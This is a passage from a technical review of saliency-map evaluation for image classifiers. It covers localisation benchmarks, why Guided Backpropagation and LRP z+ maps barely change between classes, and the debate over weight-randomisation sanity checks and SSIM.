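A second measure, rank accuracy, is a closer test of whether a map fills in an object. If the object has K pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie on it. A map that marks only a thin outline does badly because the outline has too few pixels. With all the objects in the scene as the target, Integrated Gradients and both versions of LRP placed over 72% of the top pixels and over 90% of the total score on objects. No other method placed more than 49% of the top pixels or 73% of the total score there. So LRP and Integrated Gradients can cover much of an object's surface, at least when the objects are smooth solids and the background is almost blank. This may not hold for a photograph of a bird in a tree, where the background has its own edges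 and texture.

### Lesions on a textured background

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, tested that harder case. Images in one class contained two round artificial lesions, each 10 pixels wide, and images in the other contained none. The background was either a slice of a real brain scan or Perlin noise, a smooth random texture. A small network modelled on VGG classified the images with about 94% accuracy on the brain scans and 98% on the noise. The researchers then compared 200 saliency maps per background with the lesions' known positions.

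The plain gradient was among the better methods on both backgrounds. LRP-0 did well on the brain scans but less well on the noise. Guided Backpropagation largely redrew the background instead of marking only the lesions, but in CLEVR-XAI it beat the gradient when the researchers counted targets of all sizes. A likely reason is that CLEVR-XAI's objects sit on a plain grey surface, so a method that outlines everything marks little besides the objects.

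The gradient and LRP-0 falsely marked lesions in images that had none, mostly brain scans. The accuracy scores don't reflect these errors because they could be computed only for images with lesions.

### When the object is not what the network uses

These tests all assume that the network bases its answer on the object. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". A faithful map for the hillside would mark the grass. If a photograph contains sheep but the network relies on the grass, a map that marks the sheep passes the localisation test but misrepresents what the network used. Li and colleagues point out that a low score is just as ambiguous, because either the method or the network may have missed the object.

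CLEVR-XAI reduces this problem by giving every scene the same uninformative background. It also repeats the test with only questions about colour, which a network can answer only by using the target object. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so the network probably relied on the target for the other questions as well. A map can still highlight the wrong part of the right object.

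Li and colleagues compared saliency maps from two classifiers trained on the same images for different tasks. They pasted objects of 53 kinds into scenes of 100 kinds, then trained one classifier to name the object and the other to name the scene. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, so the object did not help identify the scene. A faithful map should therefore mark the object for the first classifier and largely ignore it for the second.

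On ResNet-50, the gradient's average score on the object fell from 0.090 for the object classifier to 0.019 for the scene classifier. The score fell from 0.076 to 0.029 for Integrated Gradients, and only from 0.050 to 0.027 for Guided Backpropagation. However, these averages depend on how each method spreads its scores. The three methods were nearly equal when the researchers compared the share of the map that fell on the object.

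They also checked how often the scene classifier's map gave the pasted object a higher score than the same patch of the scene without the object. On ResNet-50 this happened in 0.5% of cases for the gradient, 11.2% for Integrated Gradients and 20.1% for Guided Backpropagation. On VGG-16 the figures were 0.6%, 12.4% and 2.7%, so Guided Backpropagation was the worst of the three on ResNet-50 but second best on VGG-16.

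## Why do some maps stay the same whichever class is explained?

Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule pass only positive signals back through the network, and in a deep network these signals converge to nearly the same pattern whichever logit they start from. The last layer, which tells the classes apart, then mostly just scales the map. Even in the two-input network with logits A and B, each method's maps for A and B differed only by a scale factor. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients avoid this because they use the true gradient, which keeps negative signals.

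### A random network returns the image

On a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat, Nie and colleagues replaced the logit of the top class with randomly chosen ones. The gradient map changed greatly, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet barely changed. To explain this, they analysed a network that had learned nothing. It consists of the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Their theorem states that, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any logit $k$ is approximately the input image, up to a scaling factor:

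$$s_k(x) \approx x$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so the map is the same for every class.

The proof starts from the map's formula. Let $w_i$ be the $i$-th filter, $y_j$ the $j$-th patch of the image, and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to logit $k$. Then

$$s_k(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^T \sum_i \max(V_{ij,k}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

where $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place in the image. Each filter contributes its own pattern if it is active on the patch and has a positive weight to the logit.

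The class affects this sum only through the weights $V$. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative half of them to zero, so their mean becomes positive, $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. When there are many filters, the sum depends almost entirely on this mean, which is the same for every logit.

The average over the filters brings in the image. Random filters point in all directions equally often, but a filter is active only if its product with the patch is positive. The active filters therefore fill the half of the space that lies on the patch's side. Their sideways components cancel, which leaves a vector in the direction of the patch:

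$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

The inner sum thus returns a copy of each patch, and the outer sum puts the overlapping copies back in place. The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y_j \rVert$. In a real photograph, dark patches have a smaller length than bright ones, so dividing by the length brightens them. The map is therefore closer to a photograph with its brightness evened out than to an exact copy.

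Guided Backpropagation needs both of its masks for this. The gradient keeps the negative weights in $V$, so the mean of $V$ is zero and the copies of the patch cancel. DeconvNet removes the negative weights but includes the inactive filters, and the mean over all filters is also zero. A companion theorem shows that the gradient and DeconvNet maps of this network are approximately Gaussian noise.

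### Small filters, max-pooling and training

The average over filters is accurate only if there are enough filters, and more are needed when each filter contains more values. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. Their random network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and its Guided Backpropagation map showed a recognisable cat.

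In a fully connected network, every "filter" covers the whole image. Guided Backpropagation produced noise on such a network with 4096 hidden units. Even after the researchers shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels, a network with 70,000 hidden units gave a poorer picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters. So the sharp maps depend on the small filters as well as on the backward rule.

Max-pooling gives DeconvNet the information about active filters that its own rule does not use. In each window, max-pooling selects an active unit over inactive ones, whose output is zero, so the signal that DeconvNet sends back usually reaches an active unit. Adding max-pooling to the random network turned DeconvNet's noise into a recognisable cat, while the other two methods' maps stayed much the same. The signal does not match the active units exactly, because a window may contain only inactive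 units or several active ones. This mismatch may explain the odd texture in DeconvNet maps.

Adding more layers makes little difference as long as the weights are random. Nie and colleagues show that the backward signals reaching the first layer still behave approximately like independent random numbers with mean zero, so the earlier argument still applies. In a VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise.

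In a trained network, patches without an edge often activate none of the first-layer filters and so drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. Guided Backpropagation therefore returns only part of the photograph, without some of the background that a plain edge detector would keep.

The argument that the trained network's map is also independent of the class is weaker. Nie's group found that two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had almost identical histograms of incoming weights. They inferred that any two neurons in the layer send nearly the same map down to the pixels. But two neurons can have identical histograms even if the same weight values are attached to different inputs. The histograms would be equally similar for the plain gradient, whose maps do change with the class.

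Setting negative signals to zero is a better explanation. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The signals for two classes with unrelated random weights start with a similarity of about 0. The first ReLU removes their negative entries, which raises the similarity to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. A layer of random weights preserves this similarity on average, and the next two ReLUs raise it to 0.49 and then 0.60. After 15 ReLUs, the number in VGG-16, it is about 0.92. This calculation ignores the link between a layer's weights and which of its units are active. That link draws the signals towards the image and makes them even more alike.

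### Three tests on VGG-16

For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two logits at random and measured the Euclidean distance between the logits' saliency maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for Guided Backpropagation.

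With random weights, the gradient map is noise, so a large distance in this test means only that each logit produces different noise. A map must change with the class to explain it, but a change is no evidence that the map marks the right pixels.

In a second test, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet hardly did. This is good evidence against the two modified methods. It is less convincing as evidence for the gradient, because Smilkov and colleagues had found that partial derivatives fluctuate widely under tiny changes that don't change the predicted class. Some of the change in the panda's gradient map may therefore be unrelated to the new label.

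The third test combined trained and random weights. The researchers used trained weights up to a certain layer and random ones above it. The Guided Backpropagation map showed less of the background as they increased the number of trained convolutional layers. Using trained weights beyond the start of the fifth and last convolutional block made almost no difference, even in the three fully connected layers that turn features into classes. The researchers also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained. Randomising the first layer blurred the map. Randomising a layer in the third block left the map sharp but with much of the background visible, and randomising one in the fifth left it sharp and free of background.

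Their ResNet-50 maps were much like those for VGG-16, apart from a grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

### Why z+ maps converge

LRP with the z+ rule has the same fault. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied it to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the first layer. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes chosen at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

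They attribute this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which are the same for every class and determine which neurons can receive any relevance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient uses the same masks and switches, yet its two maps differ in the network with logits A and B. The masks determine where relevance can go, but a rule may still send different amounts there for different classes. Sixt and colleagues also reject this explanation and propose one based on the signs of the numbers.

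Under the z+ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of nonnegative shares. Suppose every layer has a left and a right neuron, and the shares are the same in every layer. The left neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 20% to the right one, and the right neuron passes 30% to the left and 70% to the right. One class starts with all its relevance on the left, and another starts with all of it on the right.

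| Layers passed | Class that starts on the left | Class that starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

Each layer mixes the two amounts and halves the difference between the classes. After ten layers, both maps are close to (0.6, 0.4), too similar to tell apart on any colour scale.

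Sixt's group prove a general version. They treat the columns of the first matrix as arrows. Since no entry is negative, the arrows span a cone that lies within the region where all coordinates are positive or zero. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces new columns, each of which is a sum of the old ones with non-negative weights, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each multiplication until it is a single direction $c$, and the whole product approaches a matrix of rank 1:

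$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ Z_3^+ \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^T, \qquad (c\,\gamma^T)\,v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The result is always the fixed pattern $c$ times a single number. The relevance $v$ from the upper layers can change that number, including its sign, but not the pattern.

The theorem concerns an infinite product of matrices that converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A 16-layer network multiplies only a finite number of matrices, so its product may still be far from rank 1. The researchers therefore simulated chains of random matrices sized like VGG-16's layers, treating its convolutions as 1 × 1. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they had converged to a single direction within the computer's numerical precision.

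Convolutions converge more slowly than fully connected layers because each one mixes only neighbouring positions. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions at all, so a stack of them could make the pattern of channels the same at each position, while which positions receive more relevance could still depend on the class.

### Measuring the convergence

To follow this in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They choose a layer, replace its relevance with two random vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, and send both down through the network by the method's own rule. At each lower layer they compare the results $a$ and $b$:

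$$s_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a^T b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

If the layers in between have become a rank-1 matrix, the two results point in the same or opposite directions. In convolutional layers, the researchers computed the similarity separately at each position. They used 200 images per network and five random vectors per image.

Every modified method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a median similarity of at least 0.99, though the LRP-αβ variant with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. Convergence required little depth, since the z+ rule reached a similarity within a millionth of 1 in a six-layer network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

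CSC uses random relevance, which no class would produce, so the researchers also compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class. On VGG-16, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50. In one photograph with a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical, and their difference was visible only on a colour scale magnified a couple of hundred times.

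An SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 is still quite high for maps of two unrelated classes. The methods that pass this test produce maps that depend on the class, but the maps for different classes often share much of their structure.

LRP-0 avoids the shrinking cone because it is gradient × input in a ReLU network, and its shares can be negative. A neuron might pass 160% of its relevance to one input and −60% to another, which can widen the difference between two classes. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use products of ordinary weight matrices, which also contain negative entries. Averaging these products over several inputs doesn't make them non-negative.

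The version of DeepLIFT that tracks positive and negative contributions separately still lets positive relevance become negative, and negative become positive, when it passes through a negative weight. As a check, Sixt's group removed this exchange so that positive and negative relevance passed down in two separate chains, and DeepLIFT then converged, as the theorem predicts.

Negative entries do not always prevent convergence, however. LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ has negative shares and still converges, probably because the positive shares count for twice as much. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and LRP still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

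The problem was easy to miss because most test images came from datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, whose pictures usually contain one main object. A map that outlines whatever is in the picture therefore looks right for the predicted class, and few people ask for the map of another class. Sixt's group add that the fault may do little harm where local detail is enough to determine the answer, as in some brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The z+ rule may have done well in CLEVR-XAI for a related reason, because the network had already used the question to pick out the object before the final layers.

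### Letting the negative signals back in

The clearest evidence that the missing negative signals are responsible comes from changing only that part of a rule. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) compares three positive-only methods on VGG-16 with counterparts that also pass negative signals. The counterpart of Guided Backpropagation is the plain gradient, and the counterpart of the z+ rule is LRP-0. The third method, RectGrad, passes a signal only if the signal times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. Its counterpart also passes signals for which this product is large and negative.

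One test compared the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, using the rank correlation of their local edge directions. Another ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC images with several kinds of object, once with a separate map for each class and once with the top class's map for every object. If the maps depend on the class, the score should be lower when the top class's map is used for every object.

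| Method | Similarity between classes | Pointing game, own map (%) | Pointing game, top class's map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad with negative signals | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP-0 | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

With positive signals only, it hardly matters which class's map one uses. Restoring the negative signals makes the maps differ, but only modestly. The gradient loses fewer than eight percentage points when the same map is used to point at every object, whereas Grad-CAM fell from 74.1% to 48.9%. Khakzar and colleagues remark that gradient maps seem to ignore the class in many images.

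Researchers disagree about whether gradient maps depend on the class. Nie and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Mahendran and Vedaldi for the claim that they depend on it strongly, while Rebuffi and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that they tend not to. How the maps are displayed may partly explain the disagreement. Rebuffi's group correlated the maps for the most and least probable classes on VGG-16, using 1000 ImageNet images. When they added the gradient's channels with their signs, the correlations were negative, so the two maps were partly opposites. Taking absolute values would make opposite maps look alike.

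### Subtracting a second map

Contrastive methods keep the z+ rule but subtract a map for the opposite of the class. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to construct the opposite, say "not a zebra". Their CLRP1 gives all the other classes equal parts of the zebra logit's score and propagates these together. CLRP2 reverses the sign of every weight that leads to the zebra logit. Both then compute

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

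where $R$ is the ordinary map and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is the map for the opposite.

The subtraction removes the pattern that all classes share. In the example with the left and right neurons, the maps after ten layers are (0.6004, 0.3996) and (0.5994, 0.4006). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0.001, −0.001), and subtracting the first from the second leaves (−0.001, 0.001). Once the colours are rescaled, the two classes have clearly different maps.

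But the remainder is tiny, and in a deeper network it could be smaller than the rounding errors. It also passes through the same layers, so with many pixels it too may settle into one pattern that differs between classes only in size and sign. Contrast also cannot recover a distinction that the z+ rule has already lost. For the network with logits A and B, CLRP1 gives (0, 0) for both, and CLRP2 gives (0, 0.33) for A and (0, 1.67) for B, which look the same because they differ only in size. Sixt and colleagues also conclude that contrastive LRP does not remove the convergence.

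Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), does the subtraction near the top of the network. It sends the class's signal through the last layer twice, once with the original weights and once with their signs reversed, and subtracts the results in the layer below. The z+ rule then propagates only this difference downwards, and the method keeps the positive part of the final map.

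Rebuffi and colleagues compared each method's maps for the most and least probable classes. Excitation Backpropagation, like Guided Backpropagation, gave correlations close to 1 at every layer, while its contrastive version came closest to 0 of all the methods. The contrastive version also did better in their pointing game on VOC. The table shows the percentage of hits at the best layer for each method.

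| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backpropagation | 84.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 57.8 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 90.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 67.0 |

The gain is about twice as large on the difficult images, which contain at least one other kind of object. However, these scores are for the best layer, and a map that stops partway down the network has passed through fewer z+ layers than a map of the pixels. Sixt's group accept that the method makes maps more class-sensitive, but warn that with more fully connected layers below the subtraction, the maps would become the same for every class again.

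### Composite LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported that composite LRP distinguishes classes better than LRP with a single rule. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, with α set to 1 and to 2.

On VGG-16, the composite partly worked. The random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the three fully connected layers and began to align only in the convolutional layers. By then, relevance was already distributed across the image differently for each class, and convolutions blur such differences only slowly. The upper layers can therefore make different regions of the map bright for different classes, but within each region the map shows the same edges and textures for every class.

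On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent the convergence across the whole image. It applies LRP-0 only to the network's single fully connected layer. Below that layer, global average pooling sends the same gradient vector to every position of the last convolutional grid, so changing the class cannot directly favour one region. The grid is only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions can mix relevance from one side to the other.

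A composite's class sensitivity therefore depends on the network as well as on the rules. The result for ResNet-50 applies to composites with LRP-αβ below the top layer. Many newer composites use LRP-γ with a moderate γ, which lets some negative shares through. Neither Sixt's group nor Khakzar and colleagues measured that case, and the latter's LRP tests covered only LRP-0 and the z+ rule. The single castle example from Montavon and colleagues suggests that such a composite can separate objects on VGG-16.

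The choice of LRP rule for deep networks has also made the maps for different classes more alike. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, but LRP-α1β0, the z+ rule, was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. The z+ rule distributes relevance in non-negative shares, which keeps it from growing as positive and negative parts cancel. This makes the maps stable but also shrinks the differences between classes at every layer.

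## Do the maps change when the network's weights are randomised?

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps change when random weights replace the trained ones. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule stay nearly the same, even when the random weights extend into the convolutional layers. Integrated Gradients maps keep the outline of the object but not the signs of the scores. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from these results about the quality of a method.

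### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues use two versions of the weight-randomisation test, both of which compare maps for the same logit before and after randomisation. In cascading randomisation, they randomise layers cumulatively, starting with the one that produces the logits and working downwards until no trained weights remain. On Inception v3 this takes 17 steps, one per block, and each step also resets the block's biases and batch-normalisation values. In single-layer randomisation, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in all the others.

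The first step of the cascade randomises the layer that links features to class names, so the logit for "junco" is no longer related to juncos. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change at this step. Randomising a single layer instead shows which layers a map depends on.

A separate test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and trained networks on them to over 95% training accuracy. The weights of these networks come from training, but the networks can only have memorised their training images, because the shuffled labels have no relation to what the images show. On new images they do no better than chance.

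The researchers compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels when each map is sorted by score. One used signed scores and the other used absolute values. The remaining two measures were SSIM and the correlation between local edge directions. To find what values unrelated maps would give, the researchers compared real ImageNet maps with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

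### Results on Inception v3

For the junco photograph, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed as the weights became random, but the Guided Backpropagation map kept its clean outlines while the upper blocks were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also show Guided Backpropagation maps for an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights look the same.

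With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after many blocks had been randomised, and the correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top of the network was randomised.

The split comes from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the Integrated Gradients formula, which keeps the photograph visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. Each score's sign is then random, but its size still depends on the pixel's brightness.

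Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested this by leaving the factor out. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of maps that included it. Similarly, in the label test, the Integrated Gradients map for a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels still showed the digit, but the map without the factor showed almost no trace of the digit.

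### Do the signs count?

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had claimed that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both visually and when measured. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in defence of Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. Their reply covers only that method on MNIST. They say explicitly that they aren't trying to show that the method can be trusted, only that the workshop paper hadn't shown it to be untrustworthy.

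They trace the high correlation to two choices, one of which is including black pixels. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in both maps, whatever the weights. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and all these pixels tie for the lowest absolute score in both maps, so the two rankings agree on which pixels come last.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is

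$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

With half the pixels black, this gives 0.86, which agrees with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly got in a simulation. With 80% black, it gives 0.98. Two unrelated networks would therefore produce a correlation close to 1 on MNIST.

With the black pixels left out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and fell no further. The remaining correlation also comes from the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by each of two unrelated random vectors, the absolute values of the two products had an average correlation of 0.424, because bright pixels tend to get large scores in both.

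The other choice was to take absolute values. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. The original signed map of an "8" highlighted whole strokes, but as more layers were randomised, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative and the highlighting broke up. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, as completeness requires when the logit shrinks. Most displays hide this because they stretch every map to the full colour range.

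The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both versions of the correlation, so the two groups now agree on the numbers but disagree about whether a viewer sees the signs. People usually display absolute values on ImageNet, and the finding that the bird stays visible after randomisation applies to those displays. It matters much less to someone who works with the signed scores.

The drop to zero is also weaker support for Integrated Gradients than it may seem, because an image multiplied by one random vector has a signed correlation of zero with the same image multiplied by another. The test shows that the signs depend on the weights, but not that they were right for the trained network.

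### Images and text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the same cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The Integrated Gradients scores changed immediately, both with and without the factor, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

BERT represents each token by a long list of numbers, and each number gets its own score. The researchers add these scores to get one per token. In a random network the scores have random signs, so adding them cancels much of the input's contribution. An image map normally involves no such sum, unless someone adds the scores for the three colour channels.

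They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. But the text and image experiments differ in several other ways, including the network, the data, the summing and the measure of similarity (SSIM for images, cosine similarity for text). The difference in sensitivity largely disappears in the Spearman correlations that their appendix gives for both. On Inception, the correlation falls to about zero once the last layer is random, with or without the factor, and on BERT the median is also close to zero. The difference is mainly in the visual structure that SSIM and human viewers detect in images.

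Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that a randomised network can be harder to explain accurately. They measured infidelity, the error in a map's predictions of changes in the output. For Integrated Gradients with the factor, infidelity was 2.8 on the trained Inception network and over 12 million once randomisation reached the middle blocks. On BERT it stayed near zero throughout. They suggest that random weights make the function less smooth, so that a fixed number of steps approximates the integral badly. Some of the change in an Integrated Gradients map would then be numerical error. But larger logits could also raise infidelity, because it is a squared error in the units of the output.

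### A bug, and the results on VGG-16

Sixt and colleagues got different Guided Backpropagation maps from those Adebayo and colleagues had published, and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation, and of its combination with Grad-CAM, identical for early layers, so the published pictures understated how much the maps change. Adebayo and colleagues later reran these experiments and reported that their conclusions stayed the same.

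The main finding doesn't depend on the faulty code. Sixt and colleagues used different software to randomise VGG-16 from the top down, and the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. Nie and colleagues had also found in their own experiments that random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

The tests by Sixt and colleagues also extended the result to LRP, which had largely escaped the published criticism. Over 200 images, the SSIM with the original map stayed close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and LRP with the z+ rule, even after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT were sensitive to the new weights. The same split appeared on ResNet-50. The insensitive methods were also the ones whose maps don't depend on the class, which is to be expected if the upper layers can only rescale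 those maps, as Sixt and colleagues' rank-1 argument holds.

With the z+ rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. A random last layer can make the logit negative, and the relevance then stays negative because the z+ rule passes it back in non-negative shares. The researchers therefore also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher SSIM. Without this step, the z+ rule would sometimes have seemed to pass the test only because the logit had changed sign. Comparing signed scores makes the test fairer to Integrated Gradients, but it can also let an insensitive method pass.

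Composite LRP gave an intermediate result. Its maps changed on VGG-16, but the underlying image structure seemed to remain, with some regions scaled up and others down.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that MNIST and ImageNet are a poor choice for this test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network may highlight the digit. The map of a random network may do the same if the network represents its input reasonably well. The two maps would then look alike even if the method works correctly. The same problem can arise with ImageNet, where many photographs have one object in the middle.

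They put this in terms of cause and effect. Write $E(x; M)$ for the map of image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ for a random one. The task affects both the trained network and the kind of image that the test uses, so they propose to average over all the tasks from which the image could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

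A method fails only if this effect is zero. Calling the task a confounder seems too strong, because the experimenter sets the weights deliberately and compares the maps on the same image. Still, the formula shows that two ordinary tasks are a narrow sample for concluding that a method ignores the network.

Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks for which a random network should give the wrong map. In the first, half of the MNIST digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to classify the digit and another to recognise the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the third, each image showed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The classes were split into two groups of five, and the correct label was always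 the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

In all three cases, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. When the image contained two objects, both methods marked the one that determined the label. In the espresso example, the maps for the random ResNet-18 and the one without the extra training marked both pictures.

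This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they are independent of the upper layers, because neither the digit networks nor the ResNet-18 was tested with only its upper layers randomised. The lower layers were also trained, and Nie and colleagues had already shown that those layers affect the map. In the task with pairs, all the labels come from one group, so the network can learn to suppress the other group in its convolutional layers. The map could then mark the right picture even if it were the same for every label. The evidence is also limited to example maps judged by eye.

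Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. But they are concerned that both methods pass the test when the tasks are chosen carefully, so the test then gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### SSIM rewards noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank saliency methods. Five of the paper's six authors also helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main argument is algebraic, so anyone can check it.

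SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and multiplies two factors. One compares the means of the two patches. It is 1 when they are equal and never larger than 1 in size. The other compares how the patches vary:

$$s = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose the means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative. Then $s$ is smallest when the covariance is zero, so the lowest possible SSIM is at most

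$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

A map of random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so it gets close to the best possible score in this test.

To put numbers on this, take maps with values between 0 and 1, for which $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated noise maps with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an SSIM of at most $0.0009 / 0.0209 \approx 0.04$. Now take a method whose map contains a fixed pattern, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, that ignores the weights completely. Add to it some noise that is different for each set of weights. If the two patches have the same mean, the SSIM before and after randomisation is:

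| Standard deviation of the added noise | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 |

The informative part of the map is equally insensitive in every row, but with enough noise the method appears to pass.

Spearman correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove that Spearman correlation, when it isn't negative, is also lowest for unrelated noise. When they scaled each map to a mean square of 1, the expected mean squared error between two unrelated maps with a mean of zero was 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value in their experiments, so by this measure their maps were hard to distinguish from noise.

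The theorem shows that speckle alone can produce a low similarity, so a noisy method can score better than a clean one without being more faithful. It doesn't show that the gradient passes by mistake. Unlike added noise, the speckle in a gradient map is always the same for the same weights and image, so if new weights produce different speckle, the map depends on the weights. Noise can't explain the SSIM values near 1 for Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule, because it only lowers SSIM.

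### What survives in the lower layers

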